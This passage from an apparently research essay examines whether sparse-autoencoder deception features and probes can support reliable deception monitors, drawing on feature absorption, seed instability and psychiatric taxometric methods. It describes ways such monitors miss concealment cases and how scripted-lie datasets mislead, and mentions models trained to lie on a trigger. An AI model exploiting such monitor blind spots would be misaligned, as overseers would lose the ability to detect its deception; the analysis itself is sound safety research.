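Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. A feature with a clear, narrow label can therefore still combine several concepts. If "misinformation in news contexts" split into falsehood and journalism, a monitor that used it would partly be detecting journalism.

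### Gaps in a broad feature

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting and absorption using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is known for every word. Some of the splits they found were harmless. For example, one dictionary had separate features for words starting with a lowercase and an uppercase L, and a probe that used both features worked much better than a probe that used either one alone. They counted a concept as split whenever giving the probe one more feature raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. An engineer could use the same rule to decide how many deception features to monitor.

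Absorption is harder to repair because the missing cases end up in features that seem to be about something else. Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed only if a probe recognised its first letter while every feature for that letter was inactive. They then estimated how much switching off each remaining feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to other letters. One feature had to have a clearly larger effect than all the others, and its direction had to align at least slightly with the probe's.

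The feature that absorbed the first letter of "short" had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly as much information about the letter. When the researchers removed its component along the probe's direction, switching the feature off no longer had much effect. A search for features similar to a deception probe could easily miss a feature like this.

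Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the criteria exclude words on which the main feature activates weakly or absorption is spread across several features. The method stops working after the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

Sparsity also affected the kind of error. When few features were active on each token, the letter features gave few false alarms but missed many words, and when many were active, the reverse was true. Rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries, while others did best with about 30 to 50 active features per token. If letters need different settings, one dictionary seems unlikely to have the right granularity for both deception and sycophancy.

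A fixed limit on active features can in theory prevent absorption, but a limit that is too tight does not. In one simulation with 12 artificial concepts, Chanin and colleagues allowed an average of two active features per input and still saw clear absorption. Based on the concepts' frequencies, an average input contained 2.14 of them, slightly more than the limit, so the dictionary could reduce its error by merging two.

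A weak sparsity penalty can also increase the number of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used an artificial task that can have only a limited number of meaningful features, and varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the size of the network's hidden layer. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared. A count of deception features is therefore hard to interpret without the sparsity setting that produced it.

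### Changing only the seed

The random seed sets an autoencoder's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then found the best one-to-one pairing between the two sets of features twice, first by comparing the directions that features write and then by comparing the weights that detect them. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

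Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained with different seeds. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of features unique to one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature in one run had a match in the other 95. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Around half of the features recurred in at least 95% of them, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

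A likely reason for the gap between 42% and 75% is that Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that features write and ignored the weights that detect them. The two studies also used different models, dictionary sizes and parts of the network. The pairing method does not explain the gap, because both teams got nearly the same results when they let several features share a match.

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between retrained dictionaries when the dictionaries were larger, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of size depended on the model. When they made the dictionary four times as large, the share of features that almost never recurred fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M. In their main GPT-2 setting, longer training reduced this share until it levelled off at about 8%.

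The dictionary's design made a large difference. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and similar sparsity. HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work under several limits on the number of active features.

| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Features recurring in at least 95% of runs | Features recurring in at most 5% of runs |
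|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sum penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The sum penalty produces the most repeatable features, but in theory it also encourages splitting and absorption most directly. A dictionary could therefore divide deception in the same misleading way on every run, so repeatability alone does not show that the features are valid.

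### What the unstable features are

The features that fail to recur, or unstable features, tend to be unimportant. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Many responded to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that switching off stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than switching off unstable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable ones. A deception feature might be stable because it concerns meaning instead of spelling, or unstable because deception is rare.

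Unstable features seldom recur individually, but as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation with 100 artificial features, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The other 80 recurred almost every time, while those in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run produced a different set.

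If the subtypes of deception share a small region in this way, one training run might split it into concealment and fabrication, and another might split it into two mixtures of them. Both dictionaries could describe the model equally well. A monitor that used all the features in the region would then depend less on the random seed than one that used only the feature with the best label.

A feature's label is a poor guide to whether the feature will recur under another seed. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it would activate with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine of 0.10 with it and responded to something else. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few features recurred from seed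 to seed, but many still received descriptions that scored well. An engineer who finds a feature with a convincing label for concealment should therefore check whether it recurs under another seed.

The public Gemma Scope dictionaries are not enough for this check because they all started from the same seed, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose. An engineer would have to train new ones, which could also improve the final dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, but the method requires several training runs instead of one.

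### Features that persist as the dictionary grows

Peng and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion when they measured how many of a small dictionary's features survive in every larger one. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using 90 million texts. For each pair of sizes, they found the largest one-to-one matching between features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They counted a feature as persistent only if it had a match at every larger size.

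Of the 4,096 features in one mid-sized Gemini dictionary, 73% persisted through all five larger sizes, and the figure for Nemotron was 69%. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison using the texts on which features were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, and found that 60% persisted for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

Changing the training text had a larger effect. Dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections, such as Wikipedia-based and other datasets, shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For comparison, principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, usually produced directions with almost no overlap between collections, and the overlap never exceeded 15%. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the theory predicts. A deception feature that is common in agent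 transcripts but rare in web text might therefore appear in a dictionary trained on one but not the other.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether lost broad features return, using known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features did best at every level of these hierarchies. The lost feature that returned most clearly was the one for words that begin with "a". The table shows how often the best feature for "a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

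| Number of features | Words in "ab" | Words in "ah" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, narrower features had taken over most words in "ab", "ap" and "as", and the broad feature covered mainly "ah". At 131,072, the broad feature was back alongside all four narrow ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones, which suggests the tight limit caused it.

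An engineer could build the same table for deception, with a column for each subtype and a row for each dictionary size. That would require labelled examples of every subtype, which are much harder to collect than words in "ab".

### Why both sets of results can be sound

Paulo and Belrose conclude that dictionaries diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries recover more of a stable set of features. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts. If 73% of 4,096 features persist, that is about 3,000 features, or roughly 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. Nearly all the rest could change from run to run without affecting the 73% figure. Conversely, 30% of a dictionary that size is about 39,000 features, which is more than enough to include the 3,000 persistent ones.

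Common, broad features may therefore be dependable while the many rare ones are not. Which group a deception feature would belong to depends on how common deception is in the training text.

Matching also gives little evidence of whether a feature still covers the same cases. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 inputs are deceptive, and 30 of those involve concealment. After full absorption, the deception feature points in the same direction as before, so the cosine is 1. It is active on 70 of the original 100 inputs, so the correlation between its old and new activity is 0.82. The feature passes both persistence tests even though it now misses every case of concealment. High persistence is therefore compatible with the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found, and a table of coverage by subtype is more useful than persistence scores to someone building a monitor.

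The two camps also disagree about which features are basic. Leask and colleagues broke the features of a large dictionary into parts that resembled the features of a smaller one. Peng and colleagues instead treated the features of their largest dictionary as basic and broke smaller dictionaries' features into them. For example, they broke a feature for "transform" in the 4,096-feature dictionary into features for the word itself, change in general, the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers, and geometry. Expressing one set of features in terms of the other does not show which set the model uses.

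Some independent evidence favors the larger dictionary in this case. If narrow features all contain the same broad direction, they should point in similar directions. Among the features for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in the largest one, so the shared component had nearly disappeared. This result covers only one family of spelling features. Applying a meta-SAE to the largest dictionary would test more broadly whether its features can still be decomposed.

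The models also differ. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, whereas most of the contrary evidence comes from activations at individual tokens inside language models. They also allowed more active features per text in their larger dictionaries, up to 128, although their persistence results held when they used 128 at every size. The dictionaries Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had only about 35 to 44 active features at every size.

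In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, raising the limit on active features from 32 to 80 increased the share of features that almost never recurred from 5% to 12%. A higher limit may therefore preserve a broad deception feature while making the narrow features around it less repeatable.

### Dictionaries with built-in levels

Some researchers have changed the dictionary's design, rather than relying on size and sparsity, so that broad and narrow features can coexist. The best-known example is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the features in a fixed order and trained several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary uses only the first group of features, and each larger one adds more, up to the full set. Each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own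 features.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the deception feature but not the concealment feature. As in the earlier example, a concealment produces the activation D + C, with both directions of length one. If the deception feature is active, the smallest dictionary reconstructs D and has a squared error of 1. If absorption has made the feature inactive, the dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Training therefore favors keeping the deception feature active on concealments.

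A Matryoshka dictionary may instead lose the narrow features. *HiPACE* argues that once a broad feature is in place, a narrow one is worth activating only if the penalty λ is below α², where α is the length of the part that the subtype adds. In the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, an ordinary dictionary did better with two narrow features when a message contained two kinds of deception. In a Matryoshka dictionary, λ would have to be below 0.25, so the dictionary would keep deception but lose the distinction between its subtypes. The argument assumes that the first feature aligns with the broad concept, which training does not guarantee.

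*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the design's results on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for feature dictionaries. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs and rebuilt the activations about as well. They take more compute to train because they rebuild the activations repeatedly, and the design doesn't ensure that another training run will produce the same features.

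A Matryoshka dictionary has levels but doesn't record which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. Researchers usually infer this afterwards by looking for pairs in which the narrow feature is active only when the broad one is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this rule can produce badly wrong pairings. One of their features responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the rule classed a feature for political parties as a subtype of the time feature. Another feature was active on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet the rule made it the parent of many unrelated features.

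Cao and colleagues also train a probe to find the direction that best separates the narrow feature's cases from other text, and they require both features to point substantially along it. The time feature does not point towards political parties, so the false pair fails this check. The same check would help with deception, where a feature that is active on almost any discussion of honesty could look like the parent of every kind of lie.

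The Tree SAE builds its feature hierarchy during training. Each narrow feature either has a broader parent or stands alone, and a feature with a parent can be active only when that parent is active. Training also requires the broad features to reconstruct as much of the input as they can before the narrower ones add detail. Periodically, it moves narrow features that have stopped activating to parents with more remaining reconstruction error.

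One experiment compared four designs on GPT-2, each with about 24,000 features. The Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE had similar rates of absorption and splitting, both lower than those of an ordinary TopK dictionary. The Tree SAE also rebuilt the activations more accurately than the Matryoshka SAE or TopK and produced many more parent-and-child pairs that met both requirements, although its training encourages such pairs, which gives it an advantage on that measure. Features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time. The fourth design, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), had the lowest rebuilding error but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting.

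The Tree SAE's advantage over the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting appeared mainly in small dictionaries of about 6,000 features and had mostly disappeared at 49,000. The Tree SAE also wasted part of its dictionary by leaving many more features permanently inactive than the other designs did. Peng and colleagues suggest that large ordinary dictionaries with a suitable limit may reduce the need for built-in levels, but they did not compare the two approaches directly.

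A strict hierarchy can also impose a relationship that does not always hold. If a Tree SAE made concealment a child of deception and a model kept a password secret as instructed, the SAE would have to either raise a false alarm by activating the deception feature or leave the concealment feature inactive.

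## Statistical tests for natural boundaries in psychiatric symptoms

Retraining a dictionary can show whether a feature recurs, but not whether cases fall into distinct groups along it. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed tests for this in the 1970s to find out whether people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a distinct group or just have more of something everyone has. These tests, called taxometric analysis, check which account fits the data better.

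Plotting everyone's scores and looking for a gap seldom works. If two groups have equally wide, bell-shaped distributions of scores and their averages differ by less than two standard deviations, the combined scores form a single hump, so the plot can miss a real category. Taxometric analysis instead uses several indicators, measurements that should be higher in members of the supposed category. It examines how the relationship between these indicators changes from low scorers to high scorers.

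### Moving a cut along the cases

The most popular procedure is MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut". *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* (Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The researcher sorts everyone by one indicator, such as a score for low mood, and places a cut near the bottom of the list. The researcher then averages a second indicator, such as insomnia, among the people above the cut and subtracts the average among the people below it. Repeating this as the cut moves up the list gives a curve of the differences.

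Suppose 200 of 1,000 people belong to a category, and their insomnia scores average 2 points higher than everyone else's. For simplicity, suppose also that all 200 have higher mood scores than the other 800, and that mood score is unrelated to insomnia within either group. A cut just above the 800 lowest mood scores separates the groups, so the average insomnia scores above and below it differ by 2 points. A cut above the lowest 500 leaves 300 non-members above it, which reduces the difference to 0.8. A cut above the lowest 900 leaves 100 members below it, which reduces the difference to 1.78.

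Now suppose there is no category, and both scores follow bell curves with a correlation r of 0.6. If p is the share of people below the cut and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, the difference in standard deviations is

rφ / (p(1 − p))

| Share of people below the cut | Difference if there is a category | Difference if there is only a dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 1.17 |
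| 50% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 1.17 |

The difference between people above and below the cut peaks at the boundary if the symptoms form a category, but follows a bowl-shaped curve if they vary along a dimension. The curve rises at the ends because a cut there separates a few extreme people who differ a lot from the rest.

Each indicator can take either role, so three indicators give six curves. Researchers usually run other procedures as well, such as MAXCOV, which divides people into slices by one indicator and measures how strongly two others vary together within each slice. If there is a category, this covariance peaks in the slice where members and non-members mix. Taxometric analysis has no single significance test, so researchers look for agreement among the procedures.

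### Turning the curves into a number

Real curves are rarely this clear. A rare category produces a peak at the far right, where the curve for a dimension also rises, and a skewed score can tilt the whole curve. For decades, researchers judged the shapes by eye. The comparison curve fit index (CCFI), introduced in 2007, replaces that judgement with a calculation.

The researcher generates two artificial populations from the real data, one with a category built in and one with only a dimension. Both reproduce features of the original, such as its score distributions and the correlations between its indicators. Running the same procedure on samples from each population gives two comparison curves. The researcher then measures how far the real curve lies from each one, using the root-mean-square residual (RMSR), a kind of average distance, and calculates

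CCFI = RMSR_dim / (RMSR_dim + RMSR_cat)

If the real curve lies 0.03 from the dimensional curve and 0.09 from the categorical one, the index is 0.03 / 0.12, or 0.25. An index of 0 means the real curve matches the dimensional curve exactly, 1 means it matches the categorical curve exactly, and 0.5 means it is equally close to both. Researchers usually treat results between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous, or between 0.4 and 0.6 if they are cautious. Stamovlasis and colleagues tried the method on artificial data and got an average index of 0.27 for data known to be dimensional and 0.90 for data known to be categorical.

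Under the usual guidelines, the method needs at least 300 cases, indicators on which the supposed groups differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations, and correlations of no more than 0.30 between indicators within each group. The index also compares only two possibilities. Stamovlasis and colleagues point out that a trait might work as a category in some people and as a dimension in others, and neither comparison population represents that case.

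### What the tests have found

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. Each finding is a conclusion about one trait or disorder in one sample. The index favoured a dimension in 240 findings and a category in 53, and was ambiguous in 24. The overall estimate was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

Haslam and colleagues also sorted the findings into 17 domains, none of which clearly favoured categories. The evidence for dimensions was strong for mood, anxiety and personality disorders. Mental disorders as a whole averaged 0.42, and normal variation, such as differences in personality, averaged 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant.

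To find exceptions, Haslam and colleagues looked for variables where different research groups had replicated a categorical result and most findings were categorical. Seven qualified: alcohol dependence, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk, pedophilia and biological sex. Support for most of them is limited, since five had only one replication and only four of the seven findings on pedophilia were categorical.

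Researchers reported a category in 58% of the 185 findings that did not use the index, compared with 17% of those that did. The difference was largest for schizotypy, a set of unusual beliefs and experiences related to schizophrenia and so to Meehl's original question, where 29 of 33 findings favoured a category without the index and only 1 of 11 did with it. An interpretability researcher who sees two groups in a histogram of feature strengths is relying on the kind of visual judgement that the index replaced.

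A random sample of 600 people would include only about six with a disorder that affects 1% of the population, so these tests could miss rare categories. But Haslam and colleagues found almost the same average in clinical samples, where disorders are common, as in community samples (0.40 and 0.41), and larger samples did not give more categorical results.

The domain closest to deception is response styles, which includes faking illness, exaggerating symptoms and managing the impression one makes. The evidence there strongly favours dimensions over categories. However, these studies compare people, while a deception monitor compares transcripts, often from a single model. People may differ by degree in how much they exaggerate even if true and false statements differ sharply. The evidence therefore supports treating deception in models as a dimension only as a starting assumption.

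Most of the exceptions involve specific behaviours or preferences, and Haslam and colleagues speculate that people may acquire such categories through learning. By analogy, training a model to lie only in response to a trigger phrase might create a real category, even if deception in other models varies by degree.

### How pooled samples create false categories

*Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 taxometric studies, containing 85 analyses, of conditions that begin in childhood. All five studies that tested attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a whole supported a dimension, as did both studies of language impairment. All four studies that tested autism as a whole, one of which also tested ADHD, supported a category.

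All four autism studies, however, had some degree of artificial admixture, meaning that researchers pooled people recruited or selected in different ways. Autism affects about 2% of children, so a random sample contains few cases, and researchers add patients from clinics. The pooled sample then has many people with severe difficulties, many with almost none, and too few in between. Across all conditions, 20 of the 31 analyses with evident or suspected admixture found a category (65%), compared with 8 of the 54 without it (15%).

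Toffalini and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether admixture alone could produce such results. They gave every simulated person a trait that followed a bell curve, so no category existed. Three indicators measured the trait, which explained 77% of the variance in each. Anyone in the top 1% received a diagnosis. The researchers drew 1,000 people at random, of whom about ten would have the diagnosis, and then added another 1,000 drawn only from diagnosed people. They repeated this 1,000 times and, for comparison, also drew 1,000 random samples of 2,000 people.

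| Sample | Median CCFI | Middle 95% of runs | Groups favoured by a clustering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random people plus 1,000 diagnosed people | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.92 | Two |
| 2,000 random people | 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.58 | One |

The lowest value in any pooled sample was 0.80, so all the pooled samples were false positives by either of the usual cut-offs. The random samples did much better but were often inconclusive, and at least 2.5% of them would have counted as categorical with a cut-off of 0.55.

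It is less clear how many published results admixture explains. Most of the categorical findings in the review came from autism research, where admixture was also most common, so something about autism could explain part of the gap between 65% and 15%. Haslam and colleagues adjusted for differences between domains and found no overall link between pooled samples and the index. The simulation also used extreme samples, with half of each drawn from the top 1%, although Toffalini and colleagues consider that broadly typical of the studies they reviewed.

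The case that ADHD is a dimension is fairly secure, because the result holds in random samples, in a clinic sample where about 72% of people had the diagnosis, and even in one study that pooled its participants. Whether autism is a dimension or a category remains an open question. Toffalini and colleagues found only one relatively unbiased piece of evidence that it is a category, a secondary analysis of siblings who did not have autism themselves.

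### Scripted honesty and scripted deception

Many studies of deception in language models instruct a model to be honest in one set of prompts and to deceive in another, then pool the results. This closely resembles recruiting patients and healthy volunteers separately. If deception varied by degree, from tactful omission to outright fabrication, the honest prompts would produce cases near one end and the deceptive prompts cases near the other, with few in between. A clean gap in the model's activations would then reflect the choice of prompts. This is an inference from psychiatry, but the same statistical reasoning applies to transcripts as to people.

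A high AUROC does not show that a category has a natural boundary. In the simulation by Toffalini and colleagues, a diagnosis was a cut-off on a continuous trait. A detector that measured the trait perfectly would score every diagnosed person above every undiagnosed person, giving an AUROC of 1, even though the trait has no gap at the cut-off. A probe can therefore detect scripted lies very well without showing that lies form a distinct category.

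Removing cases from a sample can create a false boundary, just as adding cases can. Psychologists call this subtractive sampling when a researcher keeps the two ends of a sample and drops the middle. A researcher who discards transcripts because the labellers could not decide whether they were deceptive does the same thing, since those transcripts are the most likely to fall between the clearly deceptive and the clearly honest ones.

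Scripts also add a problem that clinics mostly do not have. The two sets of prompts differ in wording as well as in what they ask for, so the activations may separate because one set contains the word "lie".

### A fair test on ordinary transcripts

A fairer test would start with a random sample of transcripts from a model's normal use, drawn before anyone had looked for deception. Adding suspicious transcripts to increase the number of cases would reintroduce the admixture. For example, combining 1,000 transcripts above the 99th-percentile threshold in Anthropic's monitor with 1,000 random ones would reproduce the simulation almost exactly.

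The sample would have to be large because the number of deceptive cases matters more than their share. Toffalini and colleagues were concerned that language impairment samples of about 600 children, with fewer than 60 likely cases, had too few to detect a category. They were more reassured by an analysis with about 100 cases. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, finding 100 cases takes 100,000 transcripts, and more if many of them share a template. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* shows that a low share does not in itself prevent a clear result. It tested for a group that would have made up 8.1% of its sample, or 313 people, and obtained a clearly dimensional result of 0.316.

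Choosing the indicators would be harder. Because of the artificial zeros in feature strengths, the weighted sum that a sparse autoencoder calculates before applying its threshold would be a better choice. It would also help to combine different kinds of measurement, such as:

- the position of the activations along a probe's direction, using a probe trained on other data
- the size of the discrepancy between what the model reported and what its logs show
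- a human rating of how badly the report would mislead its reader

Several features from one dictionary would probably be too similar to make good indicators. Even with well-chosen indicators, the result might be inconclusive. Toffalini and colleagues note that if a trait is a dimension, indicators that measure it well will also correlate within each group, which violates one of the method's requirements.

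Researchers could check the procedure by including properties whose structure they already know. Psychologists use biological sex this way, and Haslam and colleagues found that taxometric studies tend to classify it as a category. For transcripts, the language a user writes in could serve as a known category and the length of the conversation as a known dimension. If the procedure misclassified either one, researchers would have little reason to trust its result for deception.

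Psychiatrists can sample from a country's population, but a model has no natural population of transcripts, and statistics can't supply one. Its transcripts depend on how people happen to use it. A gap might appear because half the transcripts come from customer service and half from coding agents, so researchers would need to repeat the test within each kind of use.

### Why clustering is not a test

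Clustering algorithms sort cases into groups by similarity, but many of them assume that groups exist. K-means, one of the most common, divides the data into however many groups the user requests, even if the cases vary continuously and form no separate groups.

More sophisticated methods can compare a one-group solution with a two-group solution, and the method that Toffalini and colleagues used in their simulation correctly found a single group in the random samples. But it assumes that each group has a bell-shaped distribution, as the simulated population did. When real scores are skewed, such a method may add a second group just to match the shape. Toffalini and colleagues cite other simulations in which common clustering methods found too many groups in realistic data.

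A good statistical fit also doesn't show whether people fall into separate groups or vary along a dimension, because both kinds of model can fit the same data equally well. Stamovlasis and colleagues used latent class analysis, a clustering method, to sort children into three classes by their ideas about the shape of the Earth. Taxometric analysis of the same data gave an average index of 0.37, which somewhat favours a dimension.

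Deserno, Bathelt and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, show how existing labels can shape the groups that clustering finds. They studied 434 children, of whom 231 were diagnosed with ADHD, 77 with autism and 126 with neither. They trained a classifier to predict each child's diagnosis from questionnaires, then clustered the children by how often it sorted each pair in the same way. Groups formed this way will tend to follow the diagnoses, because the diagnoses determined which differences between children counted.

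The groups were very stable when Deserno and colleagues repeated the clustering on random subsets of 80% of the children. Stability is weak evidence for a category, though, because dividing adults into short, medium and tall would also give stable groups. Deserno and colleagues sensibly added a taxometric analysis, because their clusters seemed to differ partly in severity. Stable clusters would also be weak evidence for a category if an interpretability researcher clustered transcripts by their scores on a deception probe, since the probe was trained on somebody's labels.

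Subtypes need the same caution. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed four studies of subtypes, and all four found categories in at least some analyses. One study sorted 456 children with autism into classes that largely reflected IQ. Toffalini and colleagues recommend accepting a subtype only if it predicts how people develop or respond to treatment better than severity alone does. Under a similar rule for features, concealment would count as a separate kind of deception only if it predicted something that the overall deception score did not.

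### How factor analysis produces HiTOP's levels

HiTOP's dimensions come from factor analysis, which starts from correlations between symptoms and looks for a smaller number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for them. With two factors F₁ and F₂, a person's score on item j is

xⱼ = aⱼ₁F₁ + aⱼ₂F₂ + eⱼ

where the loadings aⱼ₁ and aⱼ₂ give the strength of each factor's influence and eⱼ is whatever the factors leave unexplained. If only one factor affects two items, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The analysis works backwards from many such correlations to the loadings.

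The levels arise because factors can correlate. If people who score high on distress also tend to score high on fear, a second analysis can explain that correlation with a broader internalising factor. The general factor is at the top and reflects the tendency of almost all psychiatric symptoms to occur together. Researchers can also work from the top down by extracting one factor, then two, then three, and tracing how the broad factors divide.

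Soda, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*, looked for the number of factors underlying 181 questionnaire items answered by 1,163 people in Japan. Five standard rules for choosing that number gave 1, 17, 23, 34 and 37. They chose 12 because it was the largest number at which they could interpret every factor. An engineer choosing the size of a feature dictionary faces a similar problem.

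Some broad factors split as HiTOP would predict, such as "obsession", which divided into checking and compulsive washing. Others did not follow the expected order. A narrow factor for fatigue appeared when there were only six factors, a broad one for social detachment remained at twelve, and "melancholy" formed from merged parts of several earlier factors. Soda and colleagues describe this as a counterexample to HiTOP's clear hierarchy. Features in learned dictionaries similarly split and merge as the dictionaries grow.

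The factors also depended on the questions. In another dataset with different questionnaires, ADHD symptoms split into impulsivity and planning instead of staying together. The general factor was most closely related to intrusive thoughts, and Soda and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because 42 of the 181 items came from one questionnaire about obsessions and compulsions. The text used to train a dictionary could distort its features in a similar way.

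The general factor was related to every type of diagnosis that participants reported, while melancholy was related only to mood disorders. This supports keeping both broad and narrow measures.

### Objections to deriving classes from correlations

Factor analysis assumes dimensions, just as clustering assumes groups. Suppose again that 20% of people belong to a category and that their average on each of two symptoms is two standard deviations higher than everyone else's. If the symptoms are uncorrelated within each group, they will have a correlation of 0.39 in the whole population. Factor analysis would explain that correlation with a continuous factor, although the cause is a category. Because factor analysis would have produced dimensions whether the underlying structure was categorical or continuous, HiTOP's dimensional form needs support from taxometric studies.

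The correlations also cannot determine how the factors should be arranged. Soda and colleagues point out that, in the kind of analysis they used, a flat set of factors fits as well as a set with a general factor if both have the same number of factors. Researchers choose between them by which is easier to interpret or more useful. The same problem arises when retrained dictionaries use different sets of features to describe the same region of activation space.

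Symptoms can also correlate without any underlying factor. Poor sleep makes it hard to concentrate, so the two would occur together even without a common cause. Deception features could likewise be active together for reasons unrelated to deception, such as a shared topic. If "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" often appear in the same transcripts, this may be because news is often about politics.

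### Genetic evidence

Genetic studies add evidence from outside the symptoms themselves. Larsson and Pettersson (2022) summarise two relevant findings in *The nature of psychopathology*. The genetic influences on diagnosed conditions such as ADHD overlap substantially with those on milder symptoms in the general population. Genetic scores derived by comparing patients with healthy people also predict those milder symptoms. Both findings would be expected if a diagnosis marks the far end of a dimension. They are not conclusive, because continuous causes can still produce a gap in behaviour, as Toffalini and colleagues note.

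Other studies address how many disorders there should be. *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025) notes that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, whose separation psychiatrists have long debated, share most of their genetic signal. From data on more than a million cases, it identifies five genetic factors that explain an average of about 66% of each disorder's genetic variance. *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* describes the five as roughly compulsive, schizophrenia and bipolar, neurodevelopmental, internalising, and substance use, and finds that they still fit well with newer data.

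These results suggest that describing the shared genetic risk takes fewer than fourteen separate disorders but more than one. The five factors also leave about a third of the genetic variance unexplained. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* separates shared from specific effects by estimating what 11 disorders have in common and then analysing what remains for each.

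However, Larsson and Pettersson call this evidence circular, because most genetic studies recruit people according to existing diagnoses and so can only regroup those categories. They recommend measuring symptoms as dimensions in large samples and deriving the structure from those data. Interpretability research has a similar weakness when researchers search for the causes of "deception" using transcripts already labelled as deceptive.

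### Boundaries that people impose

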